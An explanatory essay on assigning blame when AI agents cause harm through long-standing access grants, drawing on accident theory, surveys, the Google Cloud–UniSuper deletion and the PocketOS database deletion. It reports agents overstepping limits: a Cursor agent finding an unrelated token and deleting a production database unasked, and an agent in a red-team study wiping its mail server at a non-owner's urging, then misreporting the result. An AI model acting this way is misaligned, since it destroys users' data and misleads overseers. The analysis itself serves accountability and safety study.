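# Who is to blame when an AI agent's failure traces to an access decision made months earlier

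## How an early access decision causes later harm

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that takes actions in other systems to complete a task. It may send email, change code or delete files. It can do so only where someone has given it access. People often grant that access long before anything goes wrong, for another purpose and sometimes for another program. By the time an agent deletes a company's records, the engineer who granted the access may have changed jobs, and the person running the agent may never have known it had that access.

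Accident researchers, product-liability lawyers and military courts that judge commanders for their troops' actions have all dealt with older versions of this problem. Applying any of their answers to an AI agent requires some understanding of how agents get access.

### Accounts, roles and tokens

An agent gets into another system much as an employee does, through an account. The account has one or more roles, each a named set of permissions, such as "viewer" or "administrator". To use the account, the agent presents a token, a string of characters that proves to a service that its holder may act. Usually anyone who has the string can use it. Network rules determine which machines can exchange traffic, so an agent with a valid token still can't reach a service if the rules block the route.

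Sometimes an owner grants access piece by piece. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an owner who uses OAuth, a standard for issuing limited tokens to programs, to let an agent read a Google Calendar but not change it. On a personal computer, the same agent software would by default have access to every file, credential and service on the machine. Agents at work also inherit access when they run under an engineer's token, because they can do whatever that token allows. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that 53% of engineers log agent actions under their own identities or personal tokens.

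The access scope of an account, role or token is the set of systems it can reach and the actions it can take there. For example, an account might be able to read and delete invoices in an archive but only read a customer database. Least privilege is the rule that an account should have only the access its job requires. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly compares such limited access to a hotel key, which lets a thief into only one room. After examining how an agent used an old, broad token to delete the production database of the software company PocketOS, the commentary also recommends that tokens expire.

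Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because the access they need is hard to specify in advance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST has no official answer yet, and in November 2026 the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI is for "super intelligence"), still gave the status as soliciting comments. Simmons, in *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, reports that the consultancy Enterprise Management Associates proposes defining the required access anew for each task and checking it when the agent acts. That would help, though someone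 still has to decide what each task needs.

### Why permissions outlast the job

A standing permission stays valid until someone withdraws it, whether or not anyone still needs it. When a job ends, the agent no longer requires any of its permissions but keeps them all, so its access becomes excessive without anyone changing a setting.

An engineer who grants too little access finds out the same afternoon, when the program stops with an error message. If she grants too much, the program works, so nothing prompts anyone to notice the mistake.

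Withdrawing access is also risky. Services may depend on an old credential without any record of it, so revoking it can break them, and Pogorelec notes that undocumented ownership makes revocation harder still. With agents, organisations also worry about spoiling something useful. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, that organisations put off the lock-down until they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Abandoned projects leave access behind as well. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an EMA survey in which 30% of agent pilots had stopped for good or paused indefinitely, and many kept the credentials and production access they had started with.

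### A chain from grant to harm

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a retailer has to copy three years of invoices into cheaper storage in February. She creates an account for the copying script and gives the account a role that can read, write and delete anything in the company's storage, because a narrower role would have to name each folder and the folders keep changing. The script finishes after a week, but the account still exists when she joins another team in May.

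In July the legal department moves its signed contracts into the same storage. In October the company brings in an agent to reduce its cloud bill, and the operator connects it through an account that already has access to the storage. The operator asks the agent to delete files that nobody has opened in two months. The agent deletes the leftover duplicate invoices, as intended, but it also deletes the contracts.

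The role is the same in October as it was in February, but the circumstances around it have changed. In February the storage held invoices, and the one person who knew how far the account could reach worked closely with it. The program using the account has also changed, and this may matter most. The script contained no command to delete anything, so its own code limited the damage it could do, although nobody had recorded that as a safeguard. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so once it took over the account, the role was the only limit left. A later, more capable model behind the same agent could widen the range of likely actions again without anyone at the retailer changing anything.

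Accident researchers would call the October deletion an active failure and the February role a latent condition, which is a weakness that does no harm until other events combine with it. The role was too broad by the standard of least privilege from its first day, but it was harmless for eight months.

### How common these conditions are

Several surveys from 2026 give some indication of how many organisations resemble the retailer. Illumio, which sells tools that restrict connections within a network, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that 70% of organisations now let AI make decisions that needed human approval a year ago, and that 49% can fully see and audit every action an agent takes. Zorz points out that 84% said yes to the looser question of whether they had visibility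 into how AI reaches data and systems.

The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said that the systems their teams use can act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes with no human approval. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, cautions that the managers were describing their own teams, so the figures show what they believe is running. In the same survey, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

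A survey for Riverbed, a network-monitoring company, seems to contradict Illumio's result. According to the headline of The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), 77% require human approval. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, makes the weaker claim that 77% hesitate to let AI act without it. The Riverbed and Illumio results can both be true, because a company may have stopped requiring approval for routine changes but still require it for payments. Illumio's 70% is best read as the share of organisations that have relaxed approval for something, and it doesn't measure how much they relaxed it.

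EMA surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the security company Cequence, and 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Yet only 32.7% provisioned agents with least privilege, and only 34.2% checked whether an agent had authority to act at the moment of action, Mascellino reports. According to Cequence, the rest of the agents run on broad standing permissions that someone reviews periodically, rarely or never. The sample is small, and Cequence, like most sponsors of such surveys, sells protection against the problem it describes. But the gap is between two answers from the same respondents, and a sponsor's interest explains such a gap less easily than it would a single alarming number.

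A company that cannot reconstruct what an agent did cannot say who or what caused the harm. Palo Alto Networks found that 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, and just over 46% of EMA's respondents could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's last thirty days. These two surveys and Illumio's, which reported 49%, asked different questions, but in each one roughly 40% to 50% of organisations had trouble with the record. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), 91% of organisations first learn what an agent did from the record, after it has acted.

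In future, AI rather than a person may make the access decision. In Illumio's survey, 26% of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access without supervision. Cybersecurity Insiders found that agents at 8% of organisations already have write access to identity providers, the systems that manage accounts and logins.

### The parties

Six parties recur in these failures. Their typical positions look roughly like this, though any given case will depart from it.

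| Party | What it typically knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who set the access scope | The original job and the reason for a broad role; little about later uses | The scope, at the time; often nothing after a move |
| Manager | Which projects have ended and who has left | Who inherits old accounts, and whether anyone reviews them |
| Operator, who runs or supervises the agent | The task and the agent's own reports; often not its full scope | The instruction, and whether to stop the agent |
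| Deployer, the organisation using the agent | Its policies, systems and past incidents, scattered over departments | All access inside its own systems |
| Vendor of a tool or cloud service | How its tokens and defaults work, and how customers in general misuse them | Defaults, warnings, the narrowest scope on offer |
| Developer of the underlying model | How the model behaves in tests; nothing about one customer's folders | Training and built-in restrictions |

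The person who knows how broad an agent's access is can rarely do anything about it. The retailer's engineer knew how broad the role was but had moved on, and the operator, who could have chosen another account, didn't know there was a reason to. Often no one is responsible for passing this knowledge to someone who can act on it. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

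To fill the gap, Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved the use should be responsible for the outcome, and the chief information security officer for the limits on access. This is a sensible way to assign work inside a company. Nandakumara also says "the vendor is never the answer", because the organisation that switched the agent on is responsible for what it does. That claim comes from an executive at a vendor, and the law is much less settled than it suggests.

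*Agents of Chaos* shows how many candidates for blame there can be even when the facts are clear. Shapira and colleagues gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to interact with a group of agents and try to break them. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted use of a shell, a text interface that can run almost any program on a machine. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, had no authority over Ash but got it to agree to keep a secret (a made-up password), then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting an email because its set-up was incomplete. When Natalie kept pressing, Ash offered to reset the whole email account. She approved twice, and Ash wiped the mail system on its own machine. It then reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email in his provider's online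 mailbox. He had to reinstall the mail server by hand.

The paper leaves open who is at fault but names five candidates: Natalie, who made the request; the agent; Chris, who had not configured access controls; the developers of the agent framework, for the unrestricted shell; and the company whose training produced a model that would escalate like this. One could add the research team, since the paper lists unrestricted shell access among the choices made for the project. Whoever left out the delete tool may also share the blame, because Ash used its excessive shell access to make up for the missing tool.

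All this happened within two weeks, with a full log and with everyone still in the building. The retailer has none of those advantages.

### Four questions in one

"Who is to blame?" is hard to answer partly because it combines several questions. Shapira and colleagues distinguish how people assign blame, how they should assign it, and how courts settle it. For access failures, it is more practical to separate four questions.

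A common test for who caused a harm is to remove one contribution and see whether the harm still happens. Chris would probably have kept his mail server if Natalie had not made her request, if the shell had not been open, or if the missing tool had been available. The test identifies many causes but does not rank them.

A person is at fault only if they fell short of what they ought to have done, given what they knew. Natalie set off the deletion but was hardly at fault, since the project had invited her to try to break things. The retailer's engineer was at fault to some degree, because her script never needed to delete anything. The operator made a comparable mistake in October by connecting an agent to an unfamiliar account without checking its role, when a check could already have found the contracts.

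The law can require a party that did nothing wrong to pay for harm, as when an employer pays for an employee's carelessness, and a contract can then shift that cost to someone else. Chris lost hours to reinstallation, though no one had decided that he should bear that loss.

The job of fixing the problem falls to whoever has the power to do so now, whether or not they misused that power earlier. The engineer may no longer have any rights over the account she created. The retailer can withdraw the role now, and the cloud vendor could make narrow roles easier to write. Neither would be admitting fault by doing so.

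Companies can settle some of this beforehand. Cloud vendors and their customers already divide security work, with the vendor protecting the cloud itself and the customer protecting what it puts there. For agents, SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) proposes that the parties agree in advance on who may do what, who has the power to halt an agent, who can prove what happened and who pays. Proof is the item most likely to fail unnoticed. When agents use engineers' personal tokens, the log of a deletion shows an engineer's name, and investigators may struggle to tell whether the engineer or the agent did it.

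## Google Cloud and UniSuper: a blank setting that acted a year later

In May 2024 an automated system at Google Cloud deleted a large part of the computing infrastructure of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, because Google's staff had left a setting blank about a year earlier. No AI agent was involved. Both companies publicly explained what happened, so the case shows more clearly than most how a decision that looks harmless can do damage long afterwards. It is also simple enough to work through step by step using a method that accident researchers have for such cases.

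### The deletion and the recovery

UniSuper is a retirement fund originally set up for people in higher education and research. At the end of March 2024, it had more than 647,000 members and over A$135 billion invested (UniSuper, 2024). Some of its systems ran in private clouds at Google, each a set of virtual machines that Google runs for a single customer.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (24 May 2024) explained the deletion. In early 2023, Google operators used an internal tool to set up one of UniSuper's private clouds through an exception process, to meet particular requirements for where its capacity was placed. They left one of the tool's input parameters blank, so the system applied a default fixed term of one year, which Google describes as "then unknown". When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud. Google notifies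 customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it got no notice.

Google dates the set-up only to "early 2023". FST Media's *UniSuper systems back online after ‘unprecedented’ outage* reports that members lost access on the evening of 1 May 2024. A one-year term ending then would have started around the beginning of May 2023, which is late for "early 2023". Google may be using the phrase loosely, or the system may have waited a while after the term ended.

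UniSuper told members of a disruption on 2 May and named Google Cloud as the source the next day. According to UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024), members could log in again from midday on 9 May, request lump-sum withdrawals online from 10 May and use the mobile app from 13 May. The last service, the retirement calculators, came back on 15 May. Pension payments and the fund's own investing carried on throughout.

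Early accounts of what survived need some correction. On 8 May the two companies said that UniSuper had kept duplicates in two geographies and that the deletion had removed both. Google later said that the deletion hit only one private cloud in one region, spread across two zones (separate sites within the region). The companies also credited backups that UniSuper held with another provider. Google later added that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, had also survived and helped with the recovery. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), which first appeared before Google's later account, claimed that without a third-party backup UniSuper would have lost everything it stored with Google. That claim now looks too strong. UniSuper said at the time only that backups had "minimised data loss", but its *What we have learned from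 our systems outage* (2025) reports that the fund lost no member data.

On 7 May Google apologised and attributed the outage to a misconfiguration on its side. A day later its cloud chief executive, Thomas Kurian, issued a joint statement with UniSuper's Peter Chun that included the words "This should not have happened". An independent audit for UniSuper later agreed on the root cause. That finding suited UniSuper, but Google had no reason to want it, so there is little doubt that the mistake was Google's. It is harder to say which decision inside Google was to blame, or whether any single one was.

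### Active failures and latent conditions

After a run of disasters in the 1980s, the British psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) traced active failures, which have an immediate bad effect, mostly to front-line staff such as pilots and control-room operators. Latent failures, as he then called latent conditions, came mostly from designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff, who work at a distance from the machinery.

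One of Reason's examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. Leaving the doors open was an active failure, but the crew was also short-handed and overworked, and managers were pressing them to keep to a tight schedule. Reason thought front-line staff in such disasters had mostly inherited defects that other people had created.

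He later replaced "latent failures" with "latent conditions" on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who helped him develop the model. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) explains that the new word allowed for decisions that leave a weakness behind without being errors in themselves. Finding a latent condition therefore doesn't establish that anyone did anything wrong.

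By Reason's definition, the blank parameter is a latent condition, since nothing bad happened for a year, although it looks like an active failure because a front-line operator left it blank while doing the job. The default was a second, older latent condition. Someone had written or configured a system that gave a private cloud an end date when the operator supplied none. Either condition alone would have been harmless. The default would not have applied if the operator had entered a value, and a default of "no end date" would have made the blank irrelevant.

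A date triggered the deletion in 2024, and there seems to have been no active failure. After reading many accident reports, including those on the Challenger space shuttle, Reason concluded that unsafe acts on the front line are common in accidents but not essential to them. An investigator looking for the last person to touch UniSuper's private cloud before the deletion might find only someone doing ordinary work on it. The hypothetical retailer's operator, by contrast, did something in October that she could have done differently.

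In the last quarter of 2023, Google automated the set-up process and retired the internal tool, so that nobody could make the same omission again. But the private clouds that operators had already created with the tool kept their settings. Google searched its database and manually reviewed every private cloud of this type for the same risk only after the deletion. If it had done this when it retired the tool, it would probably have found UniSuper's end date months before the deletion. Companies make the same mistake with agents when they shut down a pilot and leave its credentials working.

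The case also complicates the advice that tokens should expire, because UniSuper's private cloud had an expiry date too. When a token expires, an owner who still needs it can issue another, so the harm is usually small and reversible. Automatic deletion on an expiry date is a bad idea, at least without first warning someone who can object.

Reason's figures on how often accidents start upstream like this come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% of them to human performance and 33% to deficient design. Reason calculated that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. That figure is low at least partly because of how the institute classified causes. It matches the share classed as failures to follow procedures, and a mistake by a badly trained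 operator would have been classed as "lack of knowledge or training" instead. The figures do support a weaker conclusion, that investigators who look beyond the operator find plenty that managers could change.

### Layers with holes

In *Human error*, a short article for doctors, Reason (2000) presented his best-known idea, which compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a layer of protection, such as an alarm, a supervisor or a written procedure, and has holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice normally does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through. Active failures make some of the holes, mostly short-lived ones, and latent conditions make others that can last for years.

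In UniSuper's case the slices were roughly these:

| Layer | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The tool's input check | It let the operator leave the field blank |
| The default value | It set a one-year term |
| Google's control procedures | The operators followed them, and the blank got through |
| Notice before deletion | It covered only deletions that a customer requested |
| The duplicate in a second zone | The same deletion removed it |
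| Backups | They survived |

Several layers are supposed to make an accident extremely unlikely. If four layers each fail one time in a hundred, independently of one another, all four fail together once in a hundred million times. The figure is that low only because the failures are assumed to be independent. Hopkins (2023), an Australian sociologist of disasters, accepts in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, a defence of Reason, that real barriers often depend on one another and that the collapse of one can bring down the rest.

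UniSuper's layers of protection depended heavily on one another. The blank parameter both scheduled the deletion and prevented a warning, since Google's system warned customers only about deletions they had requested. The second zone protected well against a fire or power cut at the first, but not against deletion of the whole private cloud. The backups survived because they were outside that cloud. Similarly, a backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the agent's account lacks the access to delete it too.

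Australia's financial regulator, APRA, seems to have drawn this lesson. Weeks after the outage, it told banks and funds to check their backups and administrator permissions, according to iTnews' *APRA presses banks, funds to check backup storage and deletion controls*. Two of the three problems in its letter concerned where organisations keep backups and who can change them. The letter did not name UniSuper, but iTnews read it as a response to the outage.

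People who use the Swiss cheese model don't always read it this way. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) showed the unlabelled diagram to health professionals who knew it well. Most understood that closing a hole makes the system safer, but few chose adding another slice as an improvement. At UniSuper, the extra slice kept two weeks of disruption from becoming a permanent loss.

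### Drift towards the edge

Reason's picture doesn't explain how the holes got there, but the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He imagined day-to-day work moving around inside a space with three edges. The organisation loses too much money to survive past the first edge, staff have more work than they can manage past the second, and accidents happen past the third. Managers push work away from the first edge by demanding efficiency, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do it. Both pressures move the work towards the third.

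People notice the first two edges every week, in budgets and overtime, but they usually discover the third only by crossing it. Extra layers of protection can make this worse, because someone who skips a precaution sees no ill effect as long as the other layers hold, and so concludes that skipping it was safe. Larouzee and Le Coze stress that Rasmussen didn't regard this as misconduct. He saw people as highly adaptive, usually finding a good way to cope with their circumstances and occasionally a bad one.

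Drift partly fits the blank parameter. Google's operators were using an exception process to put capacity where it had to go, the sort of workaround Rasmussen had in mind. If they had left the same field blank before and the private clouds had worked, they would have had good reason to think the field didn't matter. But Google described a single set-up and gave no sign of a habit, so drift is only a guess here. It fits the retailer's engineer better, because each script that runs smoothly on a broad role makes the next broad role seem more normal.

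Drift also spreads blame differently from Reason's model. Reason's analysis ends with a list of decisions, each made by someone. After a long drift there may be no decision worth singling out, only many small ones that looked reasonable at the time. Responsibility then falls mainly on whoever set the pressures, or on whoever could have made the third edge visible and didn't.

### Hindsight and the substitution test

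Anyone who judges the operator today knows what the blank field led to, and that knowledge distorts their judgement. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. He told one group nothing about the result, and told each of four other groups that a different ending had happened. Everyone then estimated from the passage how likely each ending had been.

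People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, compared with about 57% among those who believed that the British had won. False endings had the same effect. The probability given to a Gurkha victory rose from about 21% to 38% among people who believed it had happened. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and they still gave it too high a probability, so an investigator can't avoid this bias just by trying to be fair.

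For the same reason, one field left blank in an internal tool in early 2023 looks like an obvious danger once people know it wiped out a pension fund's systems. Hopkins argues that hindsight is harmful when people use it to allocate blame, especially in negligence cases, but helpful when they use it for prevention, because it exposes things the participants couldn't have seen. The two uses are hard to separate in practice because the same report often serves both.

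Reason accepted that some actions deserve blame. He wanted a just culture, which he defined as a shared understanding of where the line falls between blameless and blameworthy actions. He argued mainly that an organisation learns about its weak points from staff who report mistakes and near misses, and that staff who expect punishment keep quiet. He also cited a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were judged blameless. If that is typical, an employer who punishes every lapse will punish blameless people most of the time.

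In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason recommended the substitution test for deciding whether to blame an individual. An investigator imagines replacing the person with a colleague of similar training and experience who knows only what the person knew at the time. If the colleague would probably have done the same, blaming the individual achieves nothing, and the investigator should look at the conditions of the work. Reason also asked, among other things, whether the person meant harm or knowingly broke a workable rule.

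The operator at Google appears to pass, since Google said that its operators followed internal control protocols and that the default was unknown. Nobody outside the company can check this, and Google hasn't said whether the tool marked the field as optional. Investigators could settle such questions with less guesswork by borrowing Fischhoff's control group. They would give the tool to several operators who have never heard of the incident and count how many leave the field blank.

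Other people at Google might be more to blame. It is hard to think of a good reason for designing the tool so that a blank field scheduled the deletion of a customer's working systems with no warning, though a competent designer could have had good reasons for a one-year term, such as clearing away test systems. The managers who retired the tool in late 2023 are harder to judge. Checking what an old tool has left behind is sensible, but plenty of competent managers wouldn't have thought of it if they believed the tool worked.

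One weakness of the test is that everybody passes if the whole trade is careless, because it compares people with their colleagues. The retailer's engineer might well pass for this reason, since few organisations apply least privilege to their agents. If she does, we can conclude only that firing her would change little, because her replacement would probably grant the same role. Whether her employer should have tolerated such roles is a separate question. Legal fault is also separate, and a Florida jury had to divide it in a case about a design choice by Tesla.

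### How far upstream to look

Critics of latent-error analysis object that an investigator who expects to find latent conditions will find them, because every organisation has undocumented defaults and hurried procedures, including those that never have an accident. Larouzee and Le Coze note that deeper investigations tend to reveal more latent conditions. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes more generally that a model's assumptions shape the procedure and so the results. Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model, but said he had never meant it as that kind of scientific theory.

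He had a better answer in 1990, when he wrote that the idea would be worthless if investigators could identify latent failures only after the accident. So a fair test of any alleged latent condition is whether someone could have found it beforehand, without knowing what it would lead to. UniSuper's passes, because a search for private clouds with an end date that no customer had requested would have found it, and Google later ran a similar check. A diagnosis such as "the company valued speed over care" would fail unless someone could first explain how to measure that preference and show that companies with more of it have more accidents.

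A second objection is that the search for causes has no natural end. The blank field leads back to a tool, then to an exception process, then to a shortage of capacity in the right place and UniSuper's decision to rent computers from Google. Hopkins agrees that the list of such causes is infinite and recommends concentrating on those that someone can control. That rules out very little at Google, which controlled the tool, the default, the procedures and the notices. Control is also a better guide to who should fix things than to who was at fault. After its audit, for example, UniSuper introduced a vendor management manual and a standard process for vendor risk, although the audit had put the root cause outside the fund.

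Reason himself had doubts about the search. In the 1997 book he wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards errors remote from the accident in time and place. He later explained that remote factors are common to many organisations and don't distinguish those that have accidents from those that don't, and that a system's managers can rarely do much about them. Other safety researchers, whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, warned in 2004 that investigations could turn into a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders".

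That warning applies to old access decisions. An inquiry that clears the operator and then puts all the blame on an engineer who left eight months earlier has only moved it to someone less able to answer. But Reason's caution concerns factors that are remote in effect as well as in time. The default at Google was old, yet it led to the deletion through two or three traceable steps. The same can be true of a broad role on a forgotten account. A decision's age alone is a poor reason to stop investigating. A better stopping point is where the investigator can no longer explain how a different decision would have prevented the harm.

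The last objection comes from critics who fear that blameless reviews leave nobody accountable, because every individual has an excuse and the fault belongs to "the system". The blameless review is software companies' version of just culture. It is a written inquiry that records what people did and why it made sense to them, on the understanding that the company won't punish them for what they disclose. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, did much to popularise the practice in 2012. Google's own reliability engineers adopted it, and Anthropic has appealed to it over its cyber tests.

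The usual reply is that the organisation answers for the failure instead, as Google did publicly in UniSuper's case. The value of that depends on what Google then changed. Reason used a classification by the sociologist Ron Westrum, which separates organisations that deny a problem, those that repair it locally and those that reform more widely. Google went beyond a local repair by checking every other customer's private cloud and correcting the automatic deletion for this kind of set-up. But it called the incident "not a systemic issue", and it has not explained publicly how a default that could delete a customer's systems remained unknown inside the company, or who was supposed to know about it. A blameless review could answer both questions without naming or punishing anyone. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether anyone at Google is now responsible for finding similar defaults.

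## PocketOS: a token with more power than its owner knew

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A production database is the live one that customers depend on. The agent used a token the company's founder, Jer Crane, had made for a different job. As with Google's blank setting, an earlier decision about a cloud system had done no harm until then. But this case also has an active failure, because the agent took a step nobody had asked for.

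Four companies were involved. PocketOS was the deployer, and Railway, a cloud company, hosted its database. Cursor sells the coding agent that PocketOS used, and Anthropic developed Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the agent. Crane and Railway have both published accounts, which agree on most of the sequence of events but not on who was at fault.

### Nine seconds

Crane described the deletion on X the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway. It searched for the token it needed to do that and found Crane's in a file unrelated to the task.

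The agent then sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it instructions. The command contained the token, the name of the operation (volumeDelete) and the volume's identifier. Railway's system accepted the token and ran the deletion without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

The volume's backups seemed to have gone with it. Railway had warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

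Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion. It wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. Crane called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and may apologise to please the user. Railway agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database, so that part of the explanation doesn't depend on the agent's word. The agent's statement about what it had assumed is weaker evidence, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason led to the command.

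### The date, the data and the token

Reports differ on the date of the deletion. Crane's account puts it on Friday 24 April. He wrote on Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, and he described 23 April as the day before it. Live Science and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also give 24 April. Leib's (2026) ABC News article, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies Saturday, because it calls Sunday the day after the incident.

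They differ more on how much data PocketOS lost. Crane's first post said, correctly as far as he knew, that three months of reservations and sign-ups were gone. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that his team had restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was back "with all their data". Neither company has published a count of records, but they agree that the data was recovered, even though the victim and the vendor had opposite interests. The lasting damage was therefore mostly a disruption of about two days. Crane had already contacted lawyers, but whether a business can legally recover the value of lost data depends on where it sues and under which rules.

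It is less clear why a half-hour repair took two days to begin. Abdelwahab explains that the old API route the agent used also deleted the backups' entries, so the backups looked unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes, and he quotes Cooper replying that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Later in the same post, Crane complains that Cooper has not responded publicly, but on Sunday he praised Cooper for stepping in the moment Cooper found out. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the delay can't safely be blamed on either man.

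PocketOS could not have counted on the disaster backups. In about March 2026, a Railway employee told another customer, in reply to a *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, that beyond a 48-hour grace period "we do not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes". Either the employee didn't know about the disaster backups or Railway didn't want customers to rely on them.

Nobody has published the date Crane made the token. He says he created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach a service, using Railway's command-line tool. Abdelwahab calls it "long-lived". It may have been in that file for weeks or years, and the difference matters because Railway changed the types of token it offered. In mid-2024, Railway's *Use the Public API* described only two types, one for a team and one for a person. By January 2026, Railway's *Public API*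 listed three, and Abdelwahab counts a fourth, OAuth.

| Type of token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted PocketOS's volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything its owner can reach | Yes; this is the type the agent found |
| Workspace | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if made for the workspace holding the database |
| Project | One environment of one project | Apparently yes, if made for production |
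| OAuth | Whatever the user approves for an outside application | Depends on the approval |

Abdelwahab says that "the right scope existed" but that Railway's process for creating a token did not make it obvious. Crane says that customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Crane overstates his case, because project tokens were limited to one environment, at least by January 2026. A project token would have protected his other projects, but probably not this database. A token for managing a live service's domains would presumably have to work in production, and Railway's documentation mentions no way to stop a project token from deleting things there. Abdelwahab overstates his case too, because Crane needed a token that could only change domains, and none of the three ordinary types offered that.

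### The case against each company

PocketOS left a powerful credential where an agent could read it. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer commented that anyone who doesn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did" should be fine. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known it could delete volumes. That is only a partial defence, because even a token limited to domains would have let whoever found it cut customers off from their service, although PocketOS could have reversed that much more easily.

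PocketOS's reliance on Railway's backups is harder to excuse. Railway had stated plainly that deleting a volume would also delete its backups. PocketOS's customers could not run their businesses without its data, yet the company had no separate copy less than three months old. UniSuper had kept backups with a second provider. Crane also doesn't say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands, which would affect how much blame the company deserves for letting the agent act freely.

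Crane directed most of his criticism at Railway rather than the model. He objected that its tokens were too broad, its backups were vulnerable, and it ran an irreversible deletion after a single command. He also pointed out that the day before the incident, Railway had promoted a new service for connecting AI agents to its platform, which he said was built on the same permissions.

Railway replied that its API had always worked this way. Once a program proves who it is, the API runs the commands it sends. Customers' automated scripts depend on that, and a confirmation prompt could break them. An agent could also answer a simple prompt by itself, which is why Crane wants confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message.

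But Railway already had a safeguard that avoids both problems. When a customer deleted a volume through its website, the deletion took effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could undo it in the meantime. This delay would work equally well for a person, a script or an agent, but Railway had not applied it to deletions made through its API. Abdelwahab hardly defends this omission, and Tom's Hardware wrote that his post appeared to admit some culpability. Cooper conceded less, telling ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Crane says that nobody granted the agent the token and that it found the token by searching for one.

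Crane's complaint against Cursor is about its advertising. He quotes its documentation on guardrails that can stop actions that might "alter or destroy production environments", and notes that it recommends human approval for privileged operations. He adds that in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to restrict an agent to reading until the user approves a plan. That bug is weak evidence here, since Crane doesn't say PocketOS was using Plan Mode. The advertised guardrail matters more. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected", and a customer who believes that may take fewer precautions.

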